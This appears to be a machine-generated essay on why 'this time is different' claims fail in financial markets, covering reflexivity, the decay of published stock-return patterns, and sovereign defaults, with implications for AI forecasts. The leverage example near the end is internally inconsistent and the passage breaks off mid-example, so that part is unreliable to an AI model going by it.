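# Why "this time is different" fails more often in financial markets than in physical technology, and what that means for AI forecasts

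## The argument that financial markets are a special case

A new-era claim, or "this time is different" for short, is a claim that old patterns no longer hold because something has fundamentally changed. People make such claims about share prices, government debts, energy sources, medicines and computers. In finance the phrase has become something of a joke because people usually quote it after a crash.

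The standard example is Irving Fisher, a Yale economist who declared in the New York Times in October 1929 that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". The Dow Jones Industrial Average had peaked at 381.17 on September 3, after growing sixfold in eight years (Time, 2014). The market dropped 11 percent on October 24, and share prices fell about 85 percent over three years. Fisher had made about ten million dollars in the market during the 1920s, and he then lost eleven million.

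Fisher had reasonable grounds for his optimism. Company earnings were strong, industrial disputes were few, and firms were investing heavily in research. Some seventy years later, the economists McGrattan and Prescott compared an estimate of what American companies were worth with what the market paid for them, and concluded that shares were undervalued even at the 1929 peak. Fisher argued in 1930 that prospective earnings justified between two-thirds and three-quarters of the rise in share prices since 1926. He blamed the crash on "the unsound financing of sound prospects", meaning leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold assets, which multiplies gains and losses. A buyer who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to hold $100 of shares loses everything when the shares fall by a tenth. If the lender then sells the shares to recover the loan, the sale pushes the price down further. So a claim about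 companies can be roughly right while the claim people remember, about the price of their shares, fails badly.

Doubters of AI forecasts cite this history because the forecasts have the same form. Anyone who predicts that AI will soon transform the economy, or that it will escape human control and kill people on a vast scale, predicts a break with long-standing regularities. A listener who cannot judge the technical case can still check how such predictions have fared before by choosing a reference class (a set of comparable past cases) and looking up the base rate (how often an outcome occurred in that set). Finance is a convenient place to look because its new-era claims come with dates and prices, so it is easy to check whether the market fell. The doubters conclude that if clever, well-informed people have nearly always been wrong when they said "this time is different" about markets,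 the same claim about AI should be heavily discounted.

### The reply in steps

One reply is that financial markets are a special case. The version below is a reconstruction, since its parts come from different writers.

1. New-era claims about financial markets usually fail.
2. They fail partly because markets react to them. People who believe a claim trade on it, and their trades change the prices that the claim was about.
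3. Nature does not react. Atoms and alloys behave in the same way whatever anyone forecasts about them.
4. So the poor record of financial new-era claims is weak evidence about forecasts of AI.

Both sides agree that claims of "this time is different" usually fail in financial markets, and the doubter's argument starts there. Economists have counted the failures most carefully for government defaults and banking crises. Whether the failure rate is as high as people commonly believe should be settled by counting rather than by argument.

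*Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) defends the idea that market reactions cause the failures. If a public forecast implies a trade with a positive average profit and no matching risk, traders will buy what it recommends until their demand has moved the price enough to eliminate the average profit. Trading on a mispricing for profit is called arbitrage. It shrinks the mispricing and removes the excess return, which is profit above the normal reward for the risk taken. Noguer i Alonso therefore calls predictability in markets "self-defeating" and contrasts a market with a weather system, which does the same thing whatever the forecast.

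Noguer i Alonso's proof is a sketch, as he says. It assumes that traders can enlarge their positions without friction. In practice they pay costs and run out of capital, so some regularities survive because exploiting them is too slow, too risky or too expensive. The reaction can also never be complete. He cites a 1980 result by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz that if prices already revealed everything, nobody would pay to gather information, and then prices could not reveal it. Much about markets therefore remains predictable, including how much prices will swing and the average reward for bearing risk.

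He also shows less than the reply needs. He shows that traders wipe out a profitable pattern, but a new-era claim is usually broader, for instance that a new technology will make a group of companies enormously profitable. If buyers believe this, they bid up the shares at once. Economists call this pricing in. Once the price reflects what buyers expect, later buyers can expect only a normal return, even if the companies go on to earn everything the optimists promised. The buyers' reaction has then removed the easy profit without making the claim about the technology false. A doubter who wants to use the case against AI forecasts has to say whether the promise of easy profit failed or the promise about the technology did.

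The contrast between markets and nature is much older. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that a forecast published with authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome it was meant to predict (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). He thought this was true of social events generally but not of natural ones.

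The conclusion about AI follows only with further assumptions. Market reactions only partly explain why financial claims fail. To the extent that the claims fail because people mistake a short trend for a permanent one, or because they want to believe, AI forecasters can make the same mistakes. The reply also depends on AI behaving like physical technology. An AI system is a physical object running mathematics, and people's opinions don't change how its chips work. But forecasts can influence the people who pay for the chips and write the laws that restrict their use.

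### What it means for a situation to be reflexive

A situation is reflexive when its participants' beliefs about it change it. When people believe a forecast and act on it, they can make it less likely to come true (a self-defeating forecast) or more likely to come true (a self-fulfilling forecast). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and traffic thickens. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

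The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. He illustrated it with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. Depositors come to believe that the bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank can pay everyone at once, it fails. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes that Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination, and that other writers later rediscovered or renamed it. One of them, the philosopher Karl Popper, called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother, and people's attempts to prevent this bring it about.

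Popper taught George Soros at the London School of Economics. Soros made a fortune as a hedge fund manager and wrote philosophy about how he did it. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2013) credits both Popper and Merton and starts from two propositions. People's views of a situation they take part in never match it perfectly, and these imperfect views influence the situation through what people do. In his account, thinking therefore has two functions, understanding the world, where causation goes from the world to the mind, and changing the world to suit oneself, where causation goes from the mind to the world. When both operate at once, the facts no longer provide an independent test of a belief, because the belief helped to produce them.

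The statement "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone thinks about it. Saying "I love you", by contrast, affects the listener, whose response may change the speaker's feelings and so the truth of the statement. Soros holds that natural science deals with statements of the first kind. People used physics to build aeroplanes, but inventing the aeroplane did not change the laws of aerodynamics.

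Soros's aeroplane example supports his distinction between markets and nature, but it also weakens it. He grants that manipulating nature may change the state of the physical world, though not the laws that govern it, and forecasts about technology are nearly always about the state of the world. "Heavier-than-air flight is physically possible" resembles "It is raining", because neither statement depends on what people believe. But whether "there will be passenger aeroplanes within twenty years" comes true depends partly on whether enough people believe it to pay for them. The same applies to an AI forecast with a date in it.

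Soros thinks that beliefs and facts in markets affect each other through feedback. Negative feedback brings people's views and the actual situation closer together, so it corrects itself and can go on forever, while positive feedback drives them further apart and cannot last. On his account, a boom begins when a real trend and a misconception about it reinforce each other. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of a building does not depend on how easily people can borrow against it. As credit becomes cheaper, property prices rise and fewer borrowers default. Lenders take this as evidence that their loans are safe and relax their standards, which makes credit easier still. Eventually expectations exceed what the facts can support, lending contracts, and forced sales bring prices down faster than they rose.

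People who agree that markets react to beliefs disagree about what the reaction does. In Noguer i Alonso's model, traders cancel a forecast by acting on it. Soros describes booms in which the believers' expectations partly come true, perhaps for years, before ruining them. Davis (2013), in *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World*, reads this as a critique of the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information, and thinks economists have wrongly treated knowledge and action as independent. Soros is more confident in his account than his evidence justifies. He cites his trading record and his anticipation of the 2008 crisis, and concedes that by Popper's standards his theory is as pseudo-scientific as the one he attacks. Still, the mechanism of the property boom is easy to follow and fits Fisher's remark about unsound financing rather well.

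Soros also weakened his own distinction between nature and society. In the body of the essay he allows that biology and the study of animal societies lie somewhere in between, and wonders whether a computerised trading program counts as a thinking participant. In a postscript, he wrote that an article by Eric Beinhocker in the same journal issue and a workshop in October 2013 had persuaded him that the sharp separation could do more harm than good in the long term, and that scholars should study the spectrum between the physical and the social sciences instead of reserving reflexivity for the social ones. This complicates the reply about AI, which depends on AI being near the physical end, because the existence of a spectrum does not show where AI belongs on it.

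### Why a reaction does not rule out a correct forecast

Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was bound to fail because people react to forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that such reactions do not necessarily make forecasts fail. They distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them to himself, from public predictions, which people can act on. They asked whether a public prediction can come true even though it alters events.

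Suppose a ministry publishes a forecast of next year's wheat price. Farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. If the price turns out to be 60 minus half the forecast, a forecast of 60 leads to a price of 30, and a forecast of 20 leads to a price of 50. A correct forecast P must equal the resulting price, so P = 60 − P/2, which gives P = 40. The ministry can forecast correctly by allowing for the farmers' reaction, even though they react fully and a higher forecast lowers the price.

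The general result, which Herbert Simon reached in the same year for election polls, requires two conditions. The outcome must stay within fixed bounds, and it must depend continuously on the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing of a square, with the forecast on the horizontal side, the outcome on the vertical side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The line showing how the outcome depends on the forecast runs unbroken from the left edge to the right, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the published forecast comes true.

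This proves only that a correct forecast exists, not that the forecaster can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how people will react, including how far they will believe him, and so may never find the right number. He can try to learn it from his mistakes. If the ministry begins at 60 and then each year publishes the previous year's price, its forecasts run 60, 30, 45, 37.5, 41.25, and approach 40. They converge because the price changes by only half as much as the forecast. If the price were instead 100 minus 1.5 times the forecast, the correct forecast would still be 40, but a ministry that started at 41 would next publish 38.5, then 42.25, then about 36.6, moving further from 40 each year.

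*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics find the continuity condition so unrealistic for social life that they think the result rarely applies. For example, suppose that a government closes schools whenever the forecast number of cases of a disease reaches 50, and that closing them cuts the number from 80 to 20. Any forecast of 50 or more then leads to 20 cases, and any lower forecast leads to 80, so no forecast can be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in economies without such jumps, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

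*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who can repeatedly try out predictions and observe the results can always find a method whose forecasts match outcomes on average, even when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. The method may pick its forecasts partly at random. The paper also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In the school example, suppose the forecaster announces 49 half the time and 51 the other half. The schools stay open after a 49, and 80 cases follow; they close after a 51, and 20 follow. Forecasts and outcomes both average 50, yet every forecast misses by 31. And for a claim about one event, such as the arrival of a new technology, there is no long series of trials over which the errors could cancel.

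Self-fulfilling forecasts raise the opposite problem. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same as others, such as depositors in a bank run. Among depositors, a forecast of calm or of a run can come true, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge. If everyone believes him, he can correctly predict a sound bank's failure without understanding anything about the bank.

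People's reaction to a forecast therefore does not by itself excuse its failure, and a forecast that comes true does not always show insight. For any claim, whether about shares, reactors, drugs or AI, it matters whether belief changes the outcome, and in which direction. Where belief changes nothing, as with rain, a run of failures counts fully against the forecasters and others who reason as they did. Where belief pushes the outcome away from the forecast, as when a warning of disaster leads to precautions, some failures show only that people listened. Where belief pulls the outcome towards the forecast, as when a prediction of rapid progress attracts the money that pays for it, some successes are weak evidence of insight. Fisher's plateau involved both effects, since confidence and credit held prices up while they lasted, and the debts that confident borrowers had run up then made the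 fall worse.

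## Stock-return patterns after they are published

Fisher's 1929 claim is hard to learn from because it mixed company profits, share prices and borrowed money. Patterns in stock returns offer a cleaner test. For decades economists have published claims that shares with some visible feature, such as a low price relative to the company's assets, earn more than other shares. Each claim has a publication date, and anyone can recalculate the return afterwards. If traders undermine such claims by acting on them, the patterns should weaken after publication.

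### How pricing in works

Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $110 in a year and want a 10 percent return for holding shares of that kind. They will pay $100 for it. Then the company announces a new product, and investors now expect the share to be worth $132. At $100 it would return 32 percent, so investors bid the price up to $120, where the expected return is 10 percent again. People who held the share before the announcement gain $20 at once. Anyone who buys afterwards earns the same 10 percent as before, even if the news is true and the share does reach $132.

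The price can also rise too far. If enthusiasm lifts the expected value to $165, the price rises to $150. If the product then does exactly what the company announced, the share will be worth $132 and the buyer will lose 12 percent, even though the company is worth a fifth more than people thought before the announcement. If instead the price had stopped at $120 and the product had failed, leaving the share worth $110, the buyer would have lost about 8 percent. So someone who knows only that late buyers lost money can't tell whether the claim about the product was false or the claim was true and the buyers overpaid.

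The efficient-market hypothesis extends the example from one announcement to all available information. Paul Samuelson argued in 1965 that properly anticipated prices fluctuate randomly, and Eugene Fama gave the empirical version in 1970. "Randomly" here means only that the price already allows for everything people expect. Apart from the normal return, the price moves only on surprises, which nobody can forecast.

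Testing the efficient-market hypothesis requires specifying which information prices should reflect and what return is normal. As Noguer i Alonso points out, a price can reflect all the public news and still not reflect the orders that only an exchange or a dealer can see. If investors demand 15 percent for holding a risky share and an economist assumes they demand 10, he will mistake the other 5 percentage points for excess return. Any test of the hypothesis is therefore also a test of the economist's assumption about risk, which economists call the joint hypothesis problem. So when shares with some feature have earned more than others, the extra return may come from a pricing mistake, which traders can correct, or from a risk that somebody has to bear.

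### Ninety-seven patterns before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff reported what had happened to 97 stock-return patterns from 80 studies in peer-reviewed journals. Each pattern rests on a predictor, a feature that investors could look up in advance, such as a company's size, the rise in its share price over the past year, or its accruals, which are roughly the profits it has recorded but not yet received in cash. For most predictors, they ranked all shares by the feature and formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares the original study had found to earn more and sold short the fifth it had found to earn less. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. In such a portfolio, rises and falls of the whole market largely cancel out, leaving mostly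 the return associated with the feature.

They then compared the portfolios' monthly returns over three periods. The portfolios returned 0.582 percent a month in the years that the original study had examined (about 27 years on average), 0.402 percent between the end of those years and publication (56 months on average), and 0.264 percent after publication (13 years on average, with data up to 2013). The annual return fell from about 7 percent to about 3 percent.

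Returns between the end of the original data and publication help show whether a pattern faded because it was luck or because traders learned about it. Researchers try many features, and journals prefer strong results, so some published patterns are accidents. If someone tosses a thousand coins ten times each, about one of them will come up heads every time, and that coin has no better chance than the others on the next toss. A pattern that came from luck should vanish as soon as the original data end, while one that traders learn about from the journal should last until the journal appears.

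To measure the two effects, McLean and Pontiff fitted this equation to the monthly returns:

return of predictor *i* in month *t* = α*ᵢ* + β₁ × (1 if the month falls between sample end and publication) + β₂ × (1 if the month falls after publication) + error

Here α*ᵢ* is the predictor's own average return in the original sample, so β₁ and β₂ measure how far it later fell short of its own record. Each explanation for the patterns predicts different values, in percentage points a month:

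| Explanation | β₁ (before publication) | β₂ (after publication) |
|---|---|---|
| Luck and selective reporting only | −0.582 | −0.582 |
| Pricing mistakes only, which traders correct fully once they read the study | about 0 | −0.582 |
| Reward for risk only | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | −0.150 | −0.337 |

The prediction for risk follows from an argument by the economist John Cochrane. Suppose small companies do worst in recessions, and investors therefore want a higher average return for holding their shares. Reading a study about this does not make the shares safer, so investors have no reason to change their portfolios and the higher return should last.

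None of the three explanations fits alone. Relative to the original 0.582, the estimated decline is 26 percent between the end of the original sample and publication, and 58 percent after publication. The plain averages give 31 and 55 percent because they count every predictor once, whereas the regression uses individual months and so gives more weight to predictors with long histories. McLean and Pontiff regard 26 percent as the most that luck can explain, since some traders will have read drafts and begun trading before the journal appeared, and the remaining 32 points as the least that publication explains. The difference between the two coefficients is unlikely to be due to chance, and the data also rule out both no decline and a complete disappearance of the patterns.

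These percentages are only a rough split between luck and trading. The estimate of −0.150 has a standard error of 0.077, so the share of the original return that disappeared before publication could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

A more serious worry is that trading became cheaper over the period, which may have weakened all patterns, published or not. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared predictors with one another within the same month, which removes any change that affects them all equally. Returns were still 0.179 points lower before publication and 0.310 points lower after it. But the difference between those figures, which is the part publication might explain, fell from 0.187 points to 0.131.

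The decline was also slow. In the first two years after publication, returns stayed about 0.2 points below the original, roughly where they had been before publication. They were about 0.4 points below in the third and fourth years, 0.2 in the fifth, and an average of about 0.34 from then on. The yearly figures are too noisy to read much into any one of them, but the overall pattern doesn't look like the instant jump from $100 to $120.

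### Signs of traders at work

If traders caused the decline, trading in the stocks concerned should also have changed. McLean and Pontiff found that the number of these shares traded was about 19 percent higher after publication, allowing for general changes over time. Short selling also shifted as the studies recommended. In the original samples, the proportion of a company's shares that short sellers had borrowed and sold was 0.14 percentage points higher for stocks a study said to sell than for those it said to buy. After publication this difference grew by another 0.32 percentage points. Volume and short selling had both begun to rise before publication, which fits the suspicion that some traders read the drafts.

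The returns of published patterns also began to move together. Before publication, a pattern's monthly return tended to rise and fall with those of other unpublished patterns (a coefficient of 0.75) and had no relation to those of published ones. After publication, the coefficient on unpublished patterns fell to 0.07 and the coefficient on published patterns rose to about 0.64. This is probably because the same funds now traded on all the published patterns, so money flowing into or out of those funds moved the patterns' returns together.

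Trading costs provide another test of whether the returns come from mispricing or are a reward for risk. A trader who tries to correct the price of a small company's shares finds few for sale, pays a wide gap between the buying and selling prices, and raises the price as he buys. He also keeps his position small because a fire or a lawsuit could hit that company alone. He stops when the remaining mispricing no longer covers these costs and risks. Patterns among shares that are costly to trade should therefore keep more of their return after publication. If the returns were simply a reward for risk, trading costs should make no difference to the decline.

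Trading costs seem to protect patterns in general, but the evidence that they slow the decline after publication is weak. After publication, patterns in shares that are costly to trade returned more than patterns in easily traded shares on all six measures of cost that McLean and Pontiff tried, though on two of them the difference could well be chance. But the costly patterns had mostly returned more before publication too, perhaps because traders had already reduced the cheap ones before anyone wrote about them. The returns on costly patterns clearly declined by less on only one measure, the dollar value of trading.

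They also found that returns fell the most for the patterns that originally had the highest returns, and suggest that traders put more money into the more profitable patterns. Luck would have the same effect, because the patterns that look best are the most likely to owe something to luck, so this finding doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

### Patterns that nobody published

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022, last revised December 2025), Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann tested whether publication weakens a pattern by looking at patterns that nobody published. They took 242 items from company accounts and share data, such as inventories, debts and market value, and combined them in almost every possible way, dividing either one item by another or the yearly change in one item by the previous year's value of another. This produced about 29,000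 ratios, with no economic reasoning behind any of them.

For each published pattern, Chen and colleagues searched the ratios for trading strategies whose return over the original study's years had a t-statistic above 2, meaning the average return was more than twice its standard error. If all 29,000 strategies were worthless, about 1,300 would pass this test by luck, but roughly 6,000 passed. After the original study's data ended, the published patterns kept 53 percent of their original return, and the average of the strategies found by the search kept 51 percent.

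So patterns found by brute force decayed about as much as patterns that economists had explained and published in peer-reviewed journals. Another search counts against the idea that both were largely luck. Chen and colleagues also built about 3,000 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for instance buying every company whose symbol begins with A and selling every one that begins with B. The portfolios that had done best in the past earned about zero afterwards, as expected if their earlier returns were pure luck. The accounting ratios kept half their return, so they must have captured something real.

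The result undermines the claim that publication caused the decline. If patients who never took a drug recover as often as those who did, the recovery of those who took it is poor evidence for the drug. In Chen and colleagues' regression on the published patterns, those not explained by risk lost 31 percent of their return when the original data ended and another 15 percent after publication, with a standard error of 12 on the second figure. McLean and Pontiff had found a loss of 26 percent when the data ended and another 32 percent after publication. When Chen and colleagues allowed instead for a general drop in returns after 2004, when fast internet was already widespread, that drop was 57 percent of the original return, and the end of a study's data had almost no effect of its own.

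The researchers do not claim that the internet was the cause. They find much the same drop, of half or more, in more than 80 percent of the patterns, whether they split each pattern's history at the end of the study's data, at the end of 2004, or wherever a statistical procedure finds the clearest break. Returns are too noisy to show which split is right. A typical pattern's return varies by about 3.5 percentage points from month to month, ten times the decline that the researchers are trying to date. With that much noise, it takes some 400 months, or 33 years, for a single pattern's average return to clearly show a decline of 0.35 points.

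Trading may explain the decline even if publication doesn't. Anyone can buy company accounts, so a hedge fund can search them for patterns without relying on academic research. If trading and processing data became cheaper, such funds could correct more pricing mistakes, including ones no paper had described.

The timing favours an explanation of this kind over luck. Chen and colleagues looked at the accounting items that best predicted returns between 1963 and 1980. The top twenty all belonged to themes, such as rapid investment, new share issues, and accruals, that economists published studies on later, in some cases by decades. The patterns kept their full strength on average until 2004, then fell to about 40 percent of it. If luck had produced them, they would have faded in 1981.

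Returns may also have fallen around 2004 for a reason other than lower trading costs. If the economy as a whole had become less risky, investors would have accepted lower returns for bearing risk, and returns would have fallen without anyone correcting a mistake. The patterns that economists had explained by risk make this less likely to be the whole story. These patterns should have lasted longest, and publication might even have strengthened them, because investors who learned from a study that certain shares were risky would have sold them and bought safer ones, widening the gap in returns. Instead, the 34 patterns in this group lost about 66 percent of their return, compared with 43 percent for the rest. The fall is reliable, although the difference between the two groups is too uncertain to rely on. Chen and colleagues suspect that referees had accepted many pricing mistakes as rewards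 for risk.

The comparison between published and unpublished patterns also has a weakness, because publishing one pattern may weaken similar unpublished ones. Traders who read about accruals, for example, may sell shares that a mined ratio would have picked too. Chen and his co-authors therefore excluded mined patterns that moved closely with any published pattern. The rest still performed much like the published ones, or somewhat worse where their original statistics were weaker. But this check compared each mined pattern only with research whose data ended at the same time or earlier. A ratio resembling accruals would have counted as independent in 1980, even though traders who read the first accruals studies years later could still have weakened it.

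Chen and colleagues accept that publishing a pricing mistake should help to remove it. The best evidence that publication matters comes from the trading data that McLean and Pontiff collected. Cheaper trading would make all patterns easier to exploit, but it would not explain why a pattern stops moving with unpublished patterns and starts moving with published ones after its study appears. The rise in short selling is weaker evidence, because McLean and Pontiff controlled for general changes over time when they tested trading volume but not when they tested short selling. Trading is therefore the most likely main cause of the decline, and publication adds an unknown amount. The 32 percent that McLean and Pontiff attribute to publication is probably too high, and their description of it as a lower bound is hard to defend.

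### Why some of the pattern remains

Neither group of researchers found that patterns vanish, and economic theory gives a reason why they shouldn't. Suppose a pattern returns 7 percent a year more than normal, and a fund with $100 million invested in it spends $3 million a year on data, staff, commissions and fees for borrowing shares. The fund keeps the other 4 percent. Other funds join in, and their trading lowers the extra return until it reaches 3 percent, when a new fund would gain nothing by joining. If it fell to 1 percent, each fund would earn $2 million a year less than normal, so funds would leave and the pattern would grow back. The extra return therefore settles at around 3 percent, which is what it costs to exploit the pattern.

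Grossman and Stiglitz used the same reasoning in 1980 to show that prices cannot reveal all information. If they did, an investor who paid for research would know no more than one who looked up the price for free, so nobody would do research. Prices would then contain many errors, and the first investor to resume research could make large profits by trading on them. The market can therefore settle only somewhere in between, with prices wrong by just enough to pay for the research that corrects them.

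In an efficient market, according to Noguer i Alonso, competition pushes the net return on a forecast to zero or below for the last trader who might still join in. The net return is the forecast return minus trading costs, the trader's own effect on the price, and the cost of the capital and borrowing he needs. McLean and Pontiff report returns before such costs, so the 3 percent a year that was left after publication may contain little or no excess return for anyone who tried to collect it.

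Some pricing mistakes are too expensive to correct even when they are large and well known. Suppose a share is worth $120 and sells for $150. A trader who sells it short will make $30 a share if the price returns to $120. But if the price first climbs to $200, he is down $50 a share, and his lenders may demand more money or his clients may withdraw theirs before it falls. Some traders who see the mistake therefore prefer to buy or hold the share and sell it later.

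### Which claim the traders defeat

A study might find that companies with growing inventories of unsold goods sell less the following year, and that their shares fall when the sales figures appear. Traders who read it would then sell these shares as soon as inventories began to grow. The price would fall earlier, and the later fall that the study had identified as a source of profit would shrink or disappear. The trades would change when the share price falls, but the companies' sales would be as bad as before.

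The study contained a claim about companies and a claim about readers' profits, and only the claim about profits was self-defeating. Soros's contrast between natural and social phenomena has a counterpart within finance. A share's price is reflexive because it consists of what people will pay. The company's sales are much less reflexive, though a high share price makes it easier for the company to raise money and expand.

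When the market prices in a correct claim, late buyers still earn their 10 percent, so pricing in can't by itself explain a fall of 85 percent like the one that followed Fisher's plateau. For a loss that large, the claim about the companies must have been wrong, buyers must have paid too much for a correct claim, or borrowed money must have forced them to sell. If the companies did not deliver, optimists can't blame the market's reaction, because trading did not stop the products from working. But a new-era claim can be right even if late buyers earn only ordinary returns, as with the $132 share.

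## Government defaults and banking crises

Borrowed money can produce a collapse like the one that began in 1929, which pricing in cannot. It was involved in the events that gave "this time is different" its bad name, when governments stopped paying their debts or banks failed together. *This Time is Different* (2009), by Rogoff and Reinhart, made the phrase well known. The two economists had worked together at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in trouble.

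### Defaults that keep returning

The book covers 66 countries, which together produced about 90 percent of the world's output in 1990. Some of the data go back to the thirteenth century, but most of the analysis begins in 1800, as Kliesen (2010) points out in *This Time Is Different*, a review of the book. Earlier histories mostly told the stories of famous bubbles one at a time. Rogoff and Reinhart instead recorded dates and amounts for government defaults, banking crises, currency collapses and bouts of very high inflation, to see what usually came before and after.

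Reinhart and Rogoff spent years gathering the numbers, as they recall in the Carnegie Council's *This Time Is Different* (2009), the transcript of their joint talk. They got house prices for many countries from a researcher who sent them confidential figures on his last day at work. Even figures on government debt were hard to find. When they worked on Argentina and Brazil at the IMF, they knew only what those governments owed to foreigners. They later discovered that governments owe similarly large sums to their own citizens, so a country could look far less indebted than it was.

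Reinhart and Rogoff found that nearly every country defaults from time to time before it becomes rich. Spain holds the record with 15 defaults. France defaulted about every 30 years until 1800, and Venezuela, the modern record holder, still defaults about every 20 years.

Reinhart and Rogoff call the belief that precedes defaults and banking crises a syndrome. In their book, experts claim that the old rules of valuation no longer apply and that the present bears little resemblance to past disasters. Rogoff later described the syndrome as the conviction that crises happen only to other people, in other countries, at other times. At the IMF, the two economists heard that Argentina was safe because it had fixed its currency to the dollar, that Brazil was safe because it had let its currency float, and that Turkey was safe because it was in Europe. All three countries then got into trouble. The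 reasons given for Argentina and Brazil contradict each other, which suggests that people wanted reassurance and accepted whatever argument was available.

Reinhart and Rogoff attribute recurring crises partly to short memories. If a country defaults every thirty years, most of the bankers and ministers in the next boom have never dealt with a default. Rogoff told PBS NewsHour (2009) that the recurring themes were ignorance of the same thing happening elsewhere and arrogance about being special. People also underestimate how fragile a heavily indebted economy is, because each boom comes with some real improvement that seems to justify it. According to Kliesen's summary of *This Time Is Different*, governments of poorer countries often treat a stroke of luck as permanent and raise their spending and borrowing to match.

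The fragility comes largely from short-term debt. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, and its government collects 20 in taxes and owes 50, all due within the year. At 2 percent interest the debt costs 1 a year, which the government can easily pay as long as lenders renew their loans. If they lose confidence and want their money back, the government must find 50, or two and a half years' taxes, and it defaults even though its taxes and debts haven't changed. Merton's sound bank fails in the same way when its depositors panic.

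This helps to explain why there is no obvious level at which debt becomes dangerous. Between 1970 and 2008, more than half of the defaults by middle-income countries occurred when the government owed less than 60 percent of a year's output, the limit in the European Union's Maastricht Treaty. Poor tax collection could also explain defaults at low debt. But if defaults depend on lenders' confidence, a government can appear safe for years and then default within weeks of lenders losing confidence, even if its debt hasn't grown.

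### The American housing boom

In the years before 2007, the new-era claim in rich countries was about stability. Swings in output had become smaller since the 1980s, which economists called the Great Moderation. Reinhart and Rogoff (2012) recall in *Causes of Financial Crises Past and Present* that people expected the trend to continue, and thought a severe financial crisis was improbable and a default by a country using the euro inconceivable.

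Meanwhile, American house prices and household debts were climbing, and the country was borrowing heavily from abroad. Lenders gave mortgages to people with no credit history or reliable income, reasoning that the house would cover the loan. Suppose a family borrows $95,000 to buy a $100,000 house, and after two years can't keep up the payments. If the house is now worth $120,000, the family can repay the loan by selling the house or taking out a larger loan against it. The lender loses nothing and records the loan as a good one. If the house is worth only $80,000, the lender loses $15,000. So while prices rise, even bad borrowers rarely cause losses, which encourages lenders to accept worse ones.

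Faster productivity growth also offered a plausible explanation for the boom, since it would have made Americans richer and better able to borrow. Kliesen cites a 2010 study in which the economists Mian and Sufi tested this explanation against another, that lenders had become more willing to lend because of innovations such as bundling mortgages into securities and selling them on. Their data supported the second explanation.

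In late 2007 Reinhart and Rogoff compared the American boom with the run-up to the worst banking crises since the Second World War. Rogoff presented the results in January 2008, when, as Reinhart later remembered, the stock market was still doing quite well. House prices, credit and foreign borrowing had all followed the usual course, and they warned that, if the pattern held, share prices and house prices would fall sharply and private debt would shrink. All of this happened. Trouble in risky mortgages had already begun in the summer of 2007, but the result still shows that the comparison with other countries was a better guide than the reasons for thinking America exempt. When the recovery proved slow, several newspaper commentators gave similar reasons, arguing that American institutions made foreign comparisons irrelevant. Reinhart and Rogoff replied that recessions which come with banking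 crises tend to be deep and long everywhere.

A banking crisis can also lead to a government default, because the state takes over private debts and loses tax revenue in the slump. In the postwar crises that the book examines, government debt rose by an average of 86 percent, adjusted for inflation, within three years. *From Financial Crash to Debt Crisis* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010) found a strong link between banking crises and government defaults in both rich and poor countries.

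### How a price rise leads to more buying

The housing example explains why lenders grew careless, and a second example shows why buying accelerated. An investor holds 100 of assets, funded by 90 of debt and 10 of his own money, or equity. His leverage, measured as assets divided by equity, is 10, and he wants to keep it there.

| Step | Assets | Debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 |
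| Prices rise 10 percent | 110 | 90 | 20 |
| He borrows 90 and buys more | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Prices fall 5 percent | 190 | 180 | 10 |
| He sells 90 and repays debt | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Suppose an investor holds 100 of assets, funded by 10 of equity and 90 of debt. A 10 percent rise in prices doubles his equity to 20, so he buys 90 more assets at the same leverage. A 5 percent fall then halves his equity to 10 and forces him to sell 90. Prices are still 4.5 percent above where they began, but he has lost everything he gained. Without the extra purchase, his equity would be 14.5.

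Ordinary buyers buy less when a price rises and more when it falls, which steadies the price. An investor with a leverage target does the reverse. If there are many like him, their purchases push the price up again, which raises their equity and lets them buy more. When the price is falling, suppose the forced sale of 90 lowers it by a further 5 percent. The investor's 100 of assets falls to 95, his equity falls to 5, and he must sell another 45. After another 5 percent fall, he must sell 22.5 more.

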